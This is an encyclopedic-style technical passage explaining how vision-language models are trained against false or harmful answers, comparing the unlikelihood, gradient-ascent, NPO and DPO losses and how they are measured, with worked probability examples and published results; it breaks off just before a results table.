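# Training vision-language models against undesired responses

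## Vision-language models and the idea of training on bad answers

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a picture contains. Developers mostly train them on examples of good answers. They can also train a model on examples of bad answers, using a loss (the quantity that training reduces) that falls as those answers become less probable. The bad answers are usually either false statements about the image or harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers developed this method in 2019 for text-only models, to stop them from insulting people and from repeating or contradicting themselves.

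### How a VLM produces an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small network called the projection converts those vectors into the format a language model uses to represent words. The language model, or language backbone, reads the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer.

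In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the open model LLaVA this way, from an existing vision encoder (CLIP), an existing language model (Vicuna) and a single matrix connecting them. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so this kind of training can change what the model writes about an image but not the vectors the encoder produces from it.

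The successor, LLaVA-1.5, came out in October 2023. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and added question-answering datasets. Training the larger version took about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Much of the early evidence on training VLMs against bad answers comes from LLaVA-1.5 and models of its generation. Such experiments are easier to run on a model that takes little compute to retrain.

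Later models kept the design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules in a family whose largest model has 235 billion parameters. But Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the backbone, and its developers pretrained all the parts together, including the encoder, after a short opening stage. Some newer models drop the encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the backbone. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that such models needed more computation to reach the same performance on images, but projected that they would catch up at scales well within current training budgets.

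Whatever the design, the backbone writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The new token joins the sequence and the backbone computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

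p(answer | image, question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a sleeping black dog and assigns the four words of "a brown dog sleeping" the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.18. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Only "brown" is wrong, but lowering the probability of any word makes the phrase less probable. A training method that lowers all four probabilities therefore also makes the correct words "dog" and "sleeping" less probable.

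### What good examples leave out

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers give the model a question with a good answer and minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each token of that answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss has no term for any other token, so the others lose probability only because the total must stay at one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) works this out in detail. The loss treats a harmless synonym and a dangerous falsehood alike, since neither is the target.

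The situation can be worse for whole responses. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) took a dataset that pairs preferred replies with rejected ones and fine-tuned a small language model on the preferred replies only. The log-probability of the rejected replies also rose, and some became more probable than the preferred ones. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which moves the model towards the general domain, here dialogue, while nothing in the loss penalises unwanted replies in the same domain.

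However, better examples of good answers can also correct some faults. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a lack of such questions in its training data, and LLaVA-1.5, with new question-answering data among other changes, scored far better on a test made up of yes/no questions. The case for training on bad answers is strongest where developers know what they want to prevent and good examples alone do not prevent it.

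### Origins in text models

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, started from a list of hostile sentences such as "you are stupid". For each one, they searched for an input that would make a dialogue model likely to produce it, then updated the model to make the sentence less probable after that input. They alternated these updates with ordinary training on normal dialogue. This ordinary training was an early form of what is now called a retain loss, an added loss on harmless examples that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. When the retain loss was weak, common words from the hostile list sometimes became improbable in normal text too, so He and Glass exempted a few very frequent words, including "you" and "are", from the updates that lowered probability.

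The name "unlikelihood training" comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), who used the method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. Language models of the time easily fell into loops, and Welleck and colleagues argued that the standard training objective was a primary cause. They added a loss that grows with the probability of tokens the model should not produce, in this case tokens that had already appeared. When a standard model generated continuations with greedy decoding, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Unlikelihood training on both single tokens and generated passages lowered the figure to 5.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7.

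A simple program can detect repetition, but detecting a contradiction depends on meaning. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) therefore used pairs of sentences that people had already labelled as consistent or contradictory. It applied the ordinary loss to the consistent replies and the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory ones. Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, so contradictions were more probable. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

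The other results were less favourable. One group of valid replies, whose consistency depended on more indirect links, also became less probable, with perplexity rising from 17.5 to 26.6. When the model read a full conversation instead of a single sentence, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5.

Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, extended the method to any response a developer might want to rule out. Their chatbot made telephone calls to older people. Annotators read machine-written conversations and marked the first remark that broke the chatbot's rules, such as an offer to play a song, which it could not do. Those remarks became the bad responses. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) applied a similar penalty to unsafe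 answers and pointed out that, because the penalty ignores meaning, lowering the probability of one wording may raise the probability of another wording of the same unsafe answer. In its experiments, this penalty needed more safety data than a loss that took meaning into account.

### False statements and harmful answers

The most studied false statement is object hallucination, in which a model names an object that is not in the image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a caption that places a mirror and a football on top of a chest when the picture shows neither. These errors may arise partly because the backbone receives incomplete information about the image. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that common encoders keep the general meaning of an image but discard texture and fine spatial detail, so the backbone must reason without them.

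A harmful answer may be entirely accurate. If a user uploads a photograph of a shelf of cleaning products and asks which two to mix to make a poisonous gas, a reply that reads the labels correctly and gives the recipe is still a bad response. Harmful and false responses also differ in what should replace them. A false statement can normally be replaced with a true one, which can be checked against the image. The replacement for a harmful response might be a refusal, a warning or some safer form of help, and people disagree about how much help is acceptable.

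### How researchers measure the results

The main measure for harmful requests is the harmful-answer rate, the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. Papers usually call it the attack success rate (ASR). The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Refusing harmful requests is normally the aim, but refusing harmless ones is a fault called over-refusal.

A low harmful-answer rate is not enough to show that a model is safe and useful, because a model that refuses every question or writes only nonsense would score zero. Broken language is a known failure of training on bad answers, so a harmful-answer rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless questions and some check that the model still writes sensible text.

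For captions, the standard measure of object hallucination is CHAIR, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced. A program picks out the objects a caption mentions, matches them to the categories of COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and checks them against the annotations. CHAIR has two versions:

- the per-object score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by all objects mentioned;
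- the per-sentence score is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object.

If a one-sentence caption names five objects and one of them is absent, the per-object score is 20% and the sentence counts as a failure. Researchers still use the measure, though not always in the same way. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) ran it on 500 COCO images with answers of up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows the same length but counts whole captions instead of sentences, which is a harsher test when a caption has several sentences. A model that mentions fewer objects also has fewer chances to be wrong, so a drop in CHAIR may mean only that the captions got shorter or vaguer.

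POPE, defined in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), uses yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of captions. Half of the objects are present. The absent ones come from three settings: random objects, popular objects that are common across the dataset, and adversarial objects that often appear alongside what the image shows. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the adversarial example of a question about skis for a snowboarding scene. Each setting has 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions across three datasets.

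Researchers often summarise POPE with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 67%. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaVA scored between 70% and 76%, not far above that, while LLaVA-1.5 at the same size scored between 84% and 87%. Training against false "yes" answers can also make a model answer "no" too often, so papers should report the share of "yes" answers alongside the score. Comparisons between papers are less reliable than they look, because a program can either search the written answer for "yes" or "no" or compare the probabilities of particular tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* could not confirm which method any of the published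 baselines it surveyed had used.

General-ability benchmarks test whether the training damaged the model's other abilities. VQA-v2 and GQA contain short questions about ordinary images, TextVQA requires the model to read text in images, ScienceQA and MMBench are multiple choice, and MM-Vet tests more open-ended conversation. The format matters because a model can pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

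### Three levels of test

A result also depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions. The easiest test repeats the training questions, so a good score may only reflect memorisation. A harder test uses held-out questions of the same kind, such as the same yes/no question about new photographs. The hardest test uses new kinds of question or input.

He and Glass ran the first two in 2019. They counted a hostile sentence as a hit if their search found an input that made the model about as likely to produce it as a normal reply. On a dataset of telephone conversations, training lowered the hit rate from 27.8% to 3.8% on the list of sentences used in training, and from 27.6% to 13.4% on a separate list. Adding 2,000 paraphrases of the training sentences lowered the rate on the separate list to 2.6%. However, the two lists were very similar. For example, one contained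 "you are stupid" and the other "you are so stupid".

For a VLM, the third level might mean a harmful request written inside the picture when all the training requests were typed. It might also mean a switch from yes/no questions to open description. Given a picture with no fork in it, a model could learn to answer "no" when asked whether there is a fork on the table, but still mention one in its caption.

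## The loss functions and what one update does to word probabilities

Training on bad responses commonly uses one of four losses: unlikelihood, gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). All four make a bad response less probable, at least relative to a better one. They differ in how strongly they change the model at each stage of training, and in whether the data must also contain a better response. Much of the analysis comes from research on "unlearning", or training a model to forget selected data. Many of these studies used text-only models, but the mathematics also applies to VLMs because the losses act on the probabilities that the language backbone assigns to words.

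### The four losses in one notation

Let y be the bad response and y⁺ a better response to the same image and question. The probability of the bad response is p(y), and p without brackets is the probability of one of its tokens, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The symbol p₀ stands for the same probability under a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training began. Training minimises one of these quantities:

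| Loss | Formula | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p), added up over the tokens of y | bad only |
| Gradient ascent | log p(y), which equals log p added up over the tokens of y | bad only |
| NPO | (2/β) · log(1 + (p(y)/p₀(y))^β) | bad only |
| DPO | −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y)/p₀(y))]) | good and bad |

β is a positive number that developers choose, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Ordinary training minimises −log p. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises log p, which raises the ordinary loss on the bad response.

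### From scores to probabilities

The backbone does not produce probabilities directly. It gives every token j in its vocabulary a score z_j, known as a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all tokens k)

The effect of a loss on the scores follows from two derivatives. When the bad token's score rises, its probability p rises at rate p(1 − p). When the score of another token j rises, p falls at rate p · p_j.

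The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), grows with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the rates gives its gradient on the scores:

- for the bad token, p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p;
- for any other token j, −p · p_j/(1 − p).

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so a step of size 1 lowers the bad token's score by p and raises the score of every other token j by p · p_j/(1 − p). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their scores rise by a total of p, and the total movement, up and down, is 2p.

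For gradient ascent, log p grows with p at the rate 1/p, and the same multiplication gives:

- for the bad token, 1 − p;
- for any other token j, −p_j.

The total movement is 2(1 − p). At a single position, the two losses push every score in the same direction, and the unlikelihood push is always p/(1 − p) times the gradient-ascent push. Only the strength differs, but it differs greatly:

| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood lowers its score by | Gradient ascent lowers its score by |
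|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood's correction shrinks as the bad token becomes less probable, while gradient ascent's grows. *CE-U* (2025) argues that an unlearning loss should give a strong correction when the model is confident in the bad token and a small one when the token is already improbable. It proposes training the model towards a copy of its own prediction in which the bad token has probability zero and the other tokens share the probability it had. This loss has the same gradient on the scores as unlikelihood.

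### Saturation

Unlikelihood also has little effect on a token that is already improbable. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) proves this more generally for a set of unwanted tokens with total probability m. If the loss is −log(1 − m), the absolute values of its gradients with respect to all the scores add up to 2m.

The experiment behind this result trained a small language model to translate English sentences into formal structures. At each position, a program checked the 32 most probable tokens and marked those that would make the structure invalid. With 600 training examples, ordinary training alone cut the probability of the invalid tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. Unlikelihood sped up early learning, putting the model 3.6 to 11.0 points ahead on a measure of accuracy after a tenth of the training, depending on the amount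 of data. The final benefit was much less certain. Over five runs with 600 examples, the average gain on the test set was 0.74 points, but individual runs ranged from a loss of 4.15 to a gain of 5.01.

Unlikelihood is therefore most useful when a model gives bad tokens substantial probability that ordinary training does not remove. One way to find such tokens is to have the model generate text, as Welleck and colleagues did in their work on repetition.

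### Where the probability goes

Suppose an image shows a fork, and the model has to name the object. It gives "knife" a probability of 0.60, "fork" 0.30, "spoon" 0.09 and everything else 0.01. For simplicity, treat "everything else" as one token. One unlikelihood step of size 1 against "knife" changes the scores as follows:

- "knife" falls by 0.60;
- "fork" rises by 0.60 × 0.30/0.40 = 0.45;
- "spoon" rises by 0.60 × 0.09/0.40 = 0.135;
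- everything else rises by 0.015.

Softmax turns the new scores into probabilities of about 0.36 for "knife", 0.52 for "fork", 0.11 for "spoon" and 0.01 for the rest. The model now gives the correct answer, "fork", although the loss did not specify it.

Suppose the model had started with "spoon" at 0.30 and "fork" at 0.09. The same step gives "spoon" 0.52 and "fork" 0.11, so the model replaces one wrong object with another. The loss contains no information about which alternative is correct, and the freed probability goes mainly to whatever was already likely.

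*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) similarly notes that in unlearning, the probability taken from a forgotten word can move to a synonym. The paper assumes that the other tokens' probabilities stay in the same ratio to one another. The exact gradient favours the leading alternative even more, because it raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. In the first version of the example, "fork" began with three quarters of the probability outside "knife" but gained about nine tenths of what "knife" lost. A second step would raise "fork" to 0.64 and slightly lower both "spoon" and everything else.

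One remedy is to name the correct answer as well. Welleck and colleagues added the ordinary loss on the right token to the unlikelihood loss on the wrong one. The table applies one step of size 1 to the harder version of the example, in which "spoon" starts ahead of "fork":

| | knife | spoon | fork | everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood on "knife" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
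| Ordinary loss on "fork" | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The ordinary loss causes most of the increase in the probability of "fork". Adding unlikelihood lowers "knife" by a further 0.19, but most of that probability goes to "spoon". Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis explains why. With equal weights on the two losses, the combined step raises the scores of all tokens other than the correct and bad ones when the bad token's probability is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the ordinary loss dominates and lowers those scores. Further steps would therefore lower "spoon", but a developer who knows that the model confuses all three objects would do better to penalise "spoon" too.

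These examples change the scores directly, but real training changes the model's parameters, which also produce the scores for every other word and image. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that an update can change the scores of tokens that the loss does not touch. The calculation for a single step describes only the direct effect on one word in one context, so finding the effects on other words and contexts requires experiments.

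### A whole sentence

A bad response usually contains many harmless words. Suppose the image shows the same fork and the bad response is "a knife on the table". The second column of this table gives an invented but plausible probability for each word, and the other columns show how far one step lowers the word's score.

| Word | Probability | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
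| knife | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unlikelihood pushes "the" down hardest because the model gives it the highest probability. The only false word, "knife", receives 16% of the total downward push. The imbalance is worse when people write the bad response and include a mistake the model would rarely make. If "knife" had a probability of 0.05, "the" would receive 19 times as much push.

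Gradient ascent does better on this measure at first, with 32% of the push on "knife". But as the sentence becomes less probable, the push on every word approaches 1, and "the" eventually receives about as much as "knife". With either loss, an update can damage the grammar that harmless text also needs. This may be one reason some trained VLMs write broken sentences.

Several methods from 2026 try to concentrate the push on the words that matter:

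- *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points out that methods which treat a response as a unit give articles and punctuation the same weight as the words that carry the unwanted knowledge. It updates only the tokens whose predictions depend most on that knowledge.
- *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) multiplies each token's gradient-ascent term by a weight based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is at that point.
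- *GAW-PO* (2026) applies token weights to the rejected response in DPO, which otherwise counts every token equally whether or not it made the response bad.

When a model makes a false statement about an image, developers may be able to mark the wrong word and penalise only that word. This is harder with harmful answers. In a recipe for a poisonous gas, each word may be harmless on its own, and the harm comes from the combination.

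### Why gradient ascent breaks models

The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of zero when the bad token's probability is zero, but the gradient ascent loss has no minimum. Under gradient ascent, halving a token's probability from 0.010 to 0.005 lowers the loss as much as halving it from 0.60 to 0.30, so the loss keeps falling with reductions that no longer make a practical difference.

Late gradient-ascent steps, taken when the bad word is already unlikely, can also change the probabilities of other words more than that of the bad word. Suppose "knife" has already fallen to 0.01, with "fork" at 0.60, "spoon" at 0.30 and everything else at 0.09. An unlikelihood step of size 1 leaves these probabilities almost unchanged. A gradient-ascent step of the same size lowers "knife" to 0.002, a fall of less than one percentage point, but it also moves "fork" to 0.68, "spoon" to 0.25 and everything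 else to 0.06. Here "fork" is the correct word, but with other words and images the same distortion can make the model overconfident in a wrong answer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result "catastrophic collapse". They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a text-only model, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They compared it with a model that had never seen those authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to matching that model at the sixth update, then quickly got worse. Stopping early can help, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

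In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much each update harmed predictions on the data to forget and on other data. Under gradient ascent, the two kinds of harm followed similar paths, and the worst damage came between about steps 20 and 40 of 60. They attribute this to the factor 1/p in the gradient, where p is the token's probability, because it gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already unlearned. To correct this, they multiply each token's term by p^α, where α is a setting. If α is 1 and the update treats this weight as fixed, the push on the bad token's score becomes p(1 − p), which fades when the token is improbable and, unlike the push from unlikelihood, also when the model is nearly certain of it. They describe the weighting as a form of early stopping, and found that even plain gradient ascent could do more good than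 harm if it stopped soon enough.

Adding a retain loss does not always prevent the collapse. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports gibberish after gradient ascent even with a term that encourages legible output.

### Replacing it with a bounded loss

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as gradient explosion. The factor 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, but softmax cancels it, so the push on a token's score never exceeds 1. The gradient on the model's parameters also depends on how sensitive the scores are to those parameters, and it can still grow as repeated updates move the model away from its starting point. Developers can cap the size of the gradient, a technique called gradient clipping, but they have to find a suitable cap by experiment.

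Pan and colleagues replaced log p with −log(1 − (1 − ε)p), where ε is a small number. This is the unlikelihood loss with an adjustment that keeps it finite when p equals 1. Its lower bound is zero, so training can minimise it in the usual way.

The second part of the method combines the loss on bad responses with two retain losses, one that measures the difference from the original model and one that is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless data. Adding the three can produce an update that lowers one loss but raises another, so the method instead calculates an update direction that reduces all three.

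Pan and colleagues tested versions of the method on Llama-3-8B, a text-only model that they trained against harmful answers. They computed a fluency score from the model's prediction loss on harmless data, and lower scores are better.

| Version | Harmful-answer rate | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.18% | 1.754 |
| Full method | 3.45% | 1.689 |
| Gradient ascent instead of the bounded loss | 3.57% | 4.266 |
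| The same, with a smaller learning rate | 5.14% | 1.924 |
| Bounded loss without the shared direction | 3.38% | 5.080 |

Gradient ascent reduced harmful answers almost as much as the full method but did much more damage to ordinary text. A smaller learning rate avoided most of that damage but left more harmful answers. The bounded loss without the shared direction (last row) gave the lowest harmful-answer rate but the worst fluency score, which is a reason not to rely on that loss alone. Although it fades for each bad token, it can still do damage while it is active, and about 97% of the updates here conflicted with the retain losses.

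Other bounded losses change which words get pushed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* compares the bad token with a set of other tokens and stops pushing altogether once the bad token is far enough below them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) raises the most probable alternative to the bad token, which would be "spoon" in the harder version of the fork example.

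### The weighting factor in NPO

NPO keeps the gradient of gradient ascent but multiplies it by a weight that shrinks as the bad response becomes improbable. Zhang and colleagues obtained it by removing the chosen response from the DPO loss. If r is the ratio p(y)/p₀(y), the weight is

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r and W are both 1 and the first step is a gradient-ascent step. As r falls towards zero, so does W, at a rate controlled by β. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used NPO with β = 0.9 on models that read images. At that value, a response whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original level has a W of about 0.03, compared with 0.77 at β = 0.1. In the limit as β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

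Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Their experiments on TOFU were consistent with this. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss met the researchers' threshold for successful forgetting while keeping most of the model's general ability. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about those authors. Strengthening the retain loss also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because it preserved sentence structure while NPO removed the facts.

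NPO's weight depends on the whole response, which makes it less precise than unlikelihood, whose gradient shrinks separately for each token as that token becomes less likely. Suppose every token in a 50-token response loses a tenth of its probability. The probability of the whole response falls to about 0.5% of its original value, and with β = 0.9 the weight drops to about 0.02. Training then almost stops, although each token is still nearly as likely as before and greedy decoding might produce the same response. The weight can also drop because a few harmless words became improbable before the important ones did.

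### The weighting factor in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO to learn from pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, multiplied by β and by the weight

σ(β · [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺))])

The weight starts at 0.5, grows if the model moves towards the rejected response, and shrinks if it moves towards the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, the weight falls to 0.27 when the chosen response has gained 10 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, and to 0.007 when it has gained 50.

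Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that raised log p for the chosen response and lowered log p for the rejected one, without the weight. They called it "unlikelihood", but in the terms used here it is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training. When they asked a model trained this way to summarise forum posts, both published answers broke down after at most seven words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They blamed this on lowering probabilities without constraint. Some reports that unlikelihood ruins a model may therefore describe a different loss, so readers need to check the formula.

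DPO is attractive for one-word answers because it changes only the scores of the chosen and rejected words. If "fork" is chosen and "knife" rejected, the terms for all the other words cancel. In the harder version of the example, suppose one step raises the score of "fork" by 0.5 and lowers that of "knife" by 0.5. The probability of "knife" then falls from 0.60 to 0.44, "fork" doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, and "spoon" rises from 0.30 to only 0.36, compared with 0.52 under unlikelihood alone.

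The cancellation ends once two longer responses diverge, because the words after that point follow different text. The loss depends only on the gap between the responses, so it can fall while both become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### The same task with three kinds of training

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including recent commercial ones, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". A suitable answer is another city, such as Paris. When models had correctly answered the version without "not", they repeated the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases.

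They then trained Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model that takes text and images as input, on 14,951 pairs of ordinary and negative questions. The bad response was the model's answer to the ordinary question. For supervised training and DPO, which need a good response, they used an answer to another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training used only the bad response. All methods included the same retain loss to preserve answers to the ordinary questions.

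The table gives results on test questions from the same source as the training data. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that belonged to the correct category, such as cities. Diversity is low when one answer dominates its category. General ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Training | Answer changed | Right kind | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
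| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 78.0% |
| Supervised | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood almost eliminated the repeated answers, and general ability hardly changed. But nearly half of the new answers were not of the right kind. The fork example suggests a better result, because other cities should be the most likely alternatives to Madrid. Training may have penalised Madrid in one question and other cities in others, so that the shared parameters learned to avoid city names after a negative question. The experiment did not test this directly.

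Supervised training had the opposite fault. The model nearly always gave the right kind of answer, but it relied too heavily on the same few. When one of these was the answer to avoid, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% before training to 18.8% afterwards.

DPO training included good responses but still produced the fewest answers of the right kind. Its loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, which can happen even if the good response remains unlikely. Yoon and colleagues did not report the probabilities that would show whether this happened.

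The pattern was similar on five other sets of questions, two of them about images. Unlikelihood training changed 89.4% of the answers, but only 57.7% of the changed answers were of the right kind. DPO changed 99.2%, but only 52.6% of those were of the right kind. Supervised training changed 86.5%, and 99.1% of those were of the right kind.

The comparison tested only one setting for each method, and other weights might give a different balance. The unlikelihood loss had a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for supervised training and DPO and 4 for the retain loss. Yoon and colleagues' own method did better than all three on this task. It amplifies the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's scores, and the correction is larger when the model's confidence in the original answer is higher. It then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On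 test questions from the same source as the training data, it changed 96.6% of the answers, 99.9% of the changed answers were of the right kind, and diversity stayed at 86.5%.

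## Penalising wrong answers and invented objects

A wrong answer about an image consists mostly of harmless words, so penalising every word can damage the model's language. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers narrowed the penalty from whole answers to clauses and individual words, and one method confined the changes to a single layer of the model. All these methods also train on good text, which can reduce errors by itself. Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, help show how much the penalty contributes.

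### Whole answers in visual dialogue

Wang, Wang and Jiang (2022), in *Unified Multimodal Model with Unlikelihood Training for Visual Dialog*, applied the unlikelihood loss to answers about images. Their model, UniMM-UL, predates the LLaVA design and builds on ViLBERT, a network that processes image and text in two connected streams. They trained it on VisDial, a collection of about 130,000 conversations, each with ten questions about a photograph. Every question has 100 candidate answers, one of which the dataset marks as correct. For each question, they applied the ordinary loss to the correct answer and the unlikelihood loss to every token of five answers sampled from the other 99.

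The "incorrect" label covers very different answers. In one example, the correct answer is "No other animals". The other candidates include the opposite ("Yes, it is"), an evasion ("Not sure") and a good alternative ("No, there are not"). The basic version of the training can penalise all three.

To test the model, Wang and colleagues ranked the 100 candidate answers by either the sum or the average of their tokens' log-probabilities. Using the sum puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total. In the table, NDCG is a ranking score that also gives credit for acceptable alternatives.

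| Scoring | Training | Correct answer ranked first | Average rank of correct answer | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Without unlikelihood | 42.09% | 13.99 | 63.89 |
| Sum | With unlikelihood | 42.70% | 10.65 | 62.86 |
| Average | Without unlikelihood | 41.17% | 8.90 | 63.53 |
| Average | With unlikelihood | 44.23% | 5.21 | 66.73 |

The penalty mainly raised the rank of correct answers that had been far down the list, but it moved few additional ones into first place. With summed scores, NDCG fell by about a point, perhaps because training had penalised some acceptable alternatives.

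Wang and colleagues dealt with that problem in a second stage of training, using the 2,000 VisDial conversations that have a relevance score for every candidate. They applied the unlikelihood loss only to candidates with a score of zero and trained normally on the rest, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. NDCG rose to 69.23 with summed scores and 72.88 with averaged scores. The model ranked the marked answer first less often, as expected when a model learns to accept several answers.

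They also ran a simplified version of this second stage with and without the penalty. The penalty raised NDCG from 65.95 to 72.21 with averaged scores, but lowered it from 67.61 to 66.47 with summed scores. The average rank of the correct answer improved either way. The penalty pushes wrong answers down quite reliably, but the evidence that it favours good alternatives depends on the scoring. The model only had to rank short, prepared answers, so these results do not measure how well it writes.

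### Clauses with invented objects

A caption of several sentences may contain one invented object among many real ones. *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies gradient ascent only to the clause that mentions the invented object. It finds these clauses without human labels by using CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. A language model first lists the objects in a caption. CLIP then scores each object against many small windows of the image, and the method keeps the highest score because most objects fill only part of a picture.

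Xing and colleagues checked this approach on 200 captions that they had labelled by hand. The average scores of real and invented objects differed by less than three points, too little to classify every object. But the extremes were reliable. Among objects that scored above 32, at most 1.6% were invented, and among those below 23, at most 2.3% were real. EFUF uses these thresholds to build three losses from the model's own captions:

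- the negative loss applies gradient ascent to clauses with an object that scores below 23;
- the positive loss applies the ordinary loss to clauses with an object that scores above 32;
- the sentence loss applies the ordinary loss to complete captions whose objects score above 27.5 on average.

The method weights the negative loss at 0.3, the positive loss at 1 and the sentence loss at 0.2. It uses punctuation to separate clauses, so the penalty still falls on the harmless words around the object. Training changes only the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language backbone, and it took three GPU-hours for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023. Unlike DPO, the method does not need paired answers.

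The next table gives results for four models before and after training. CHAIR here is the share of captions with at least one invented object. For the human check, people read 100 captions from each model.

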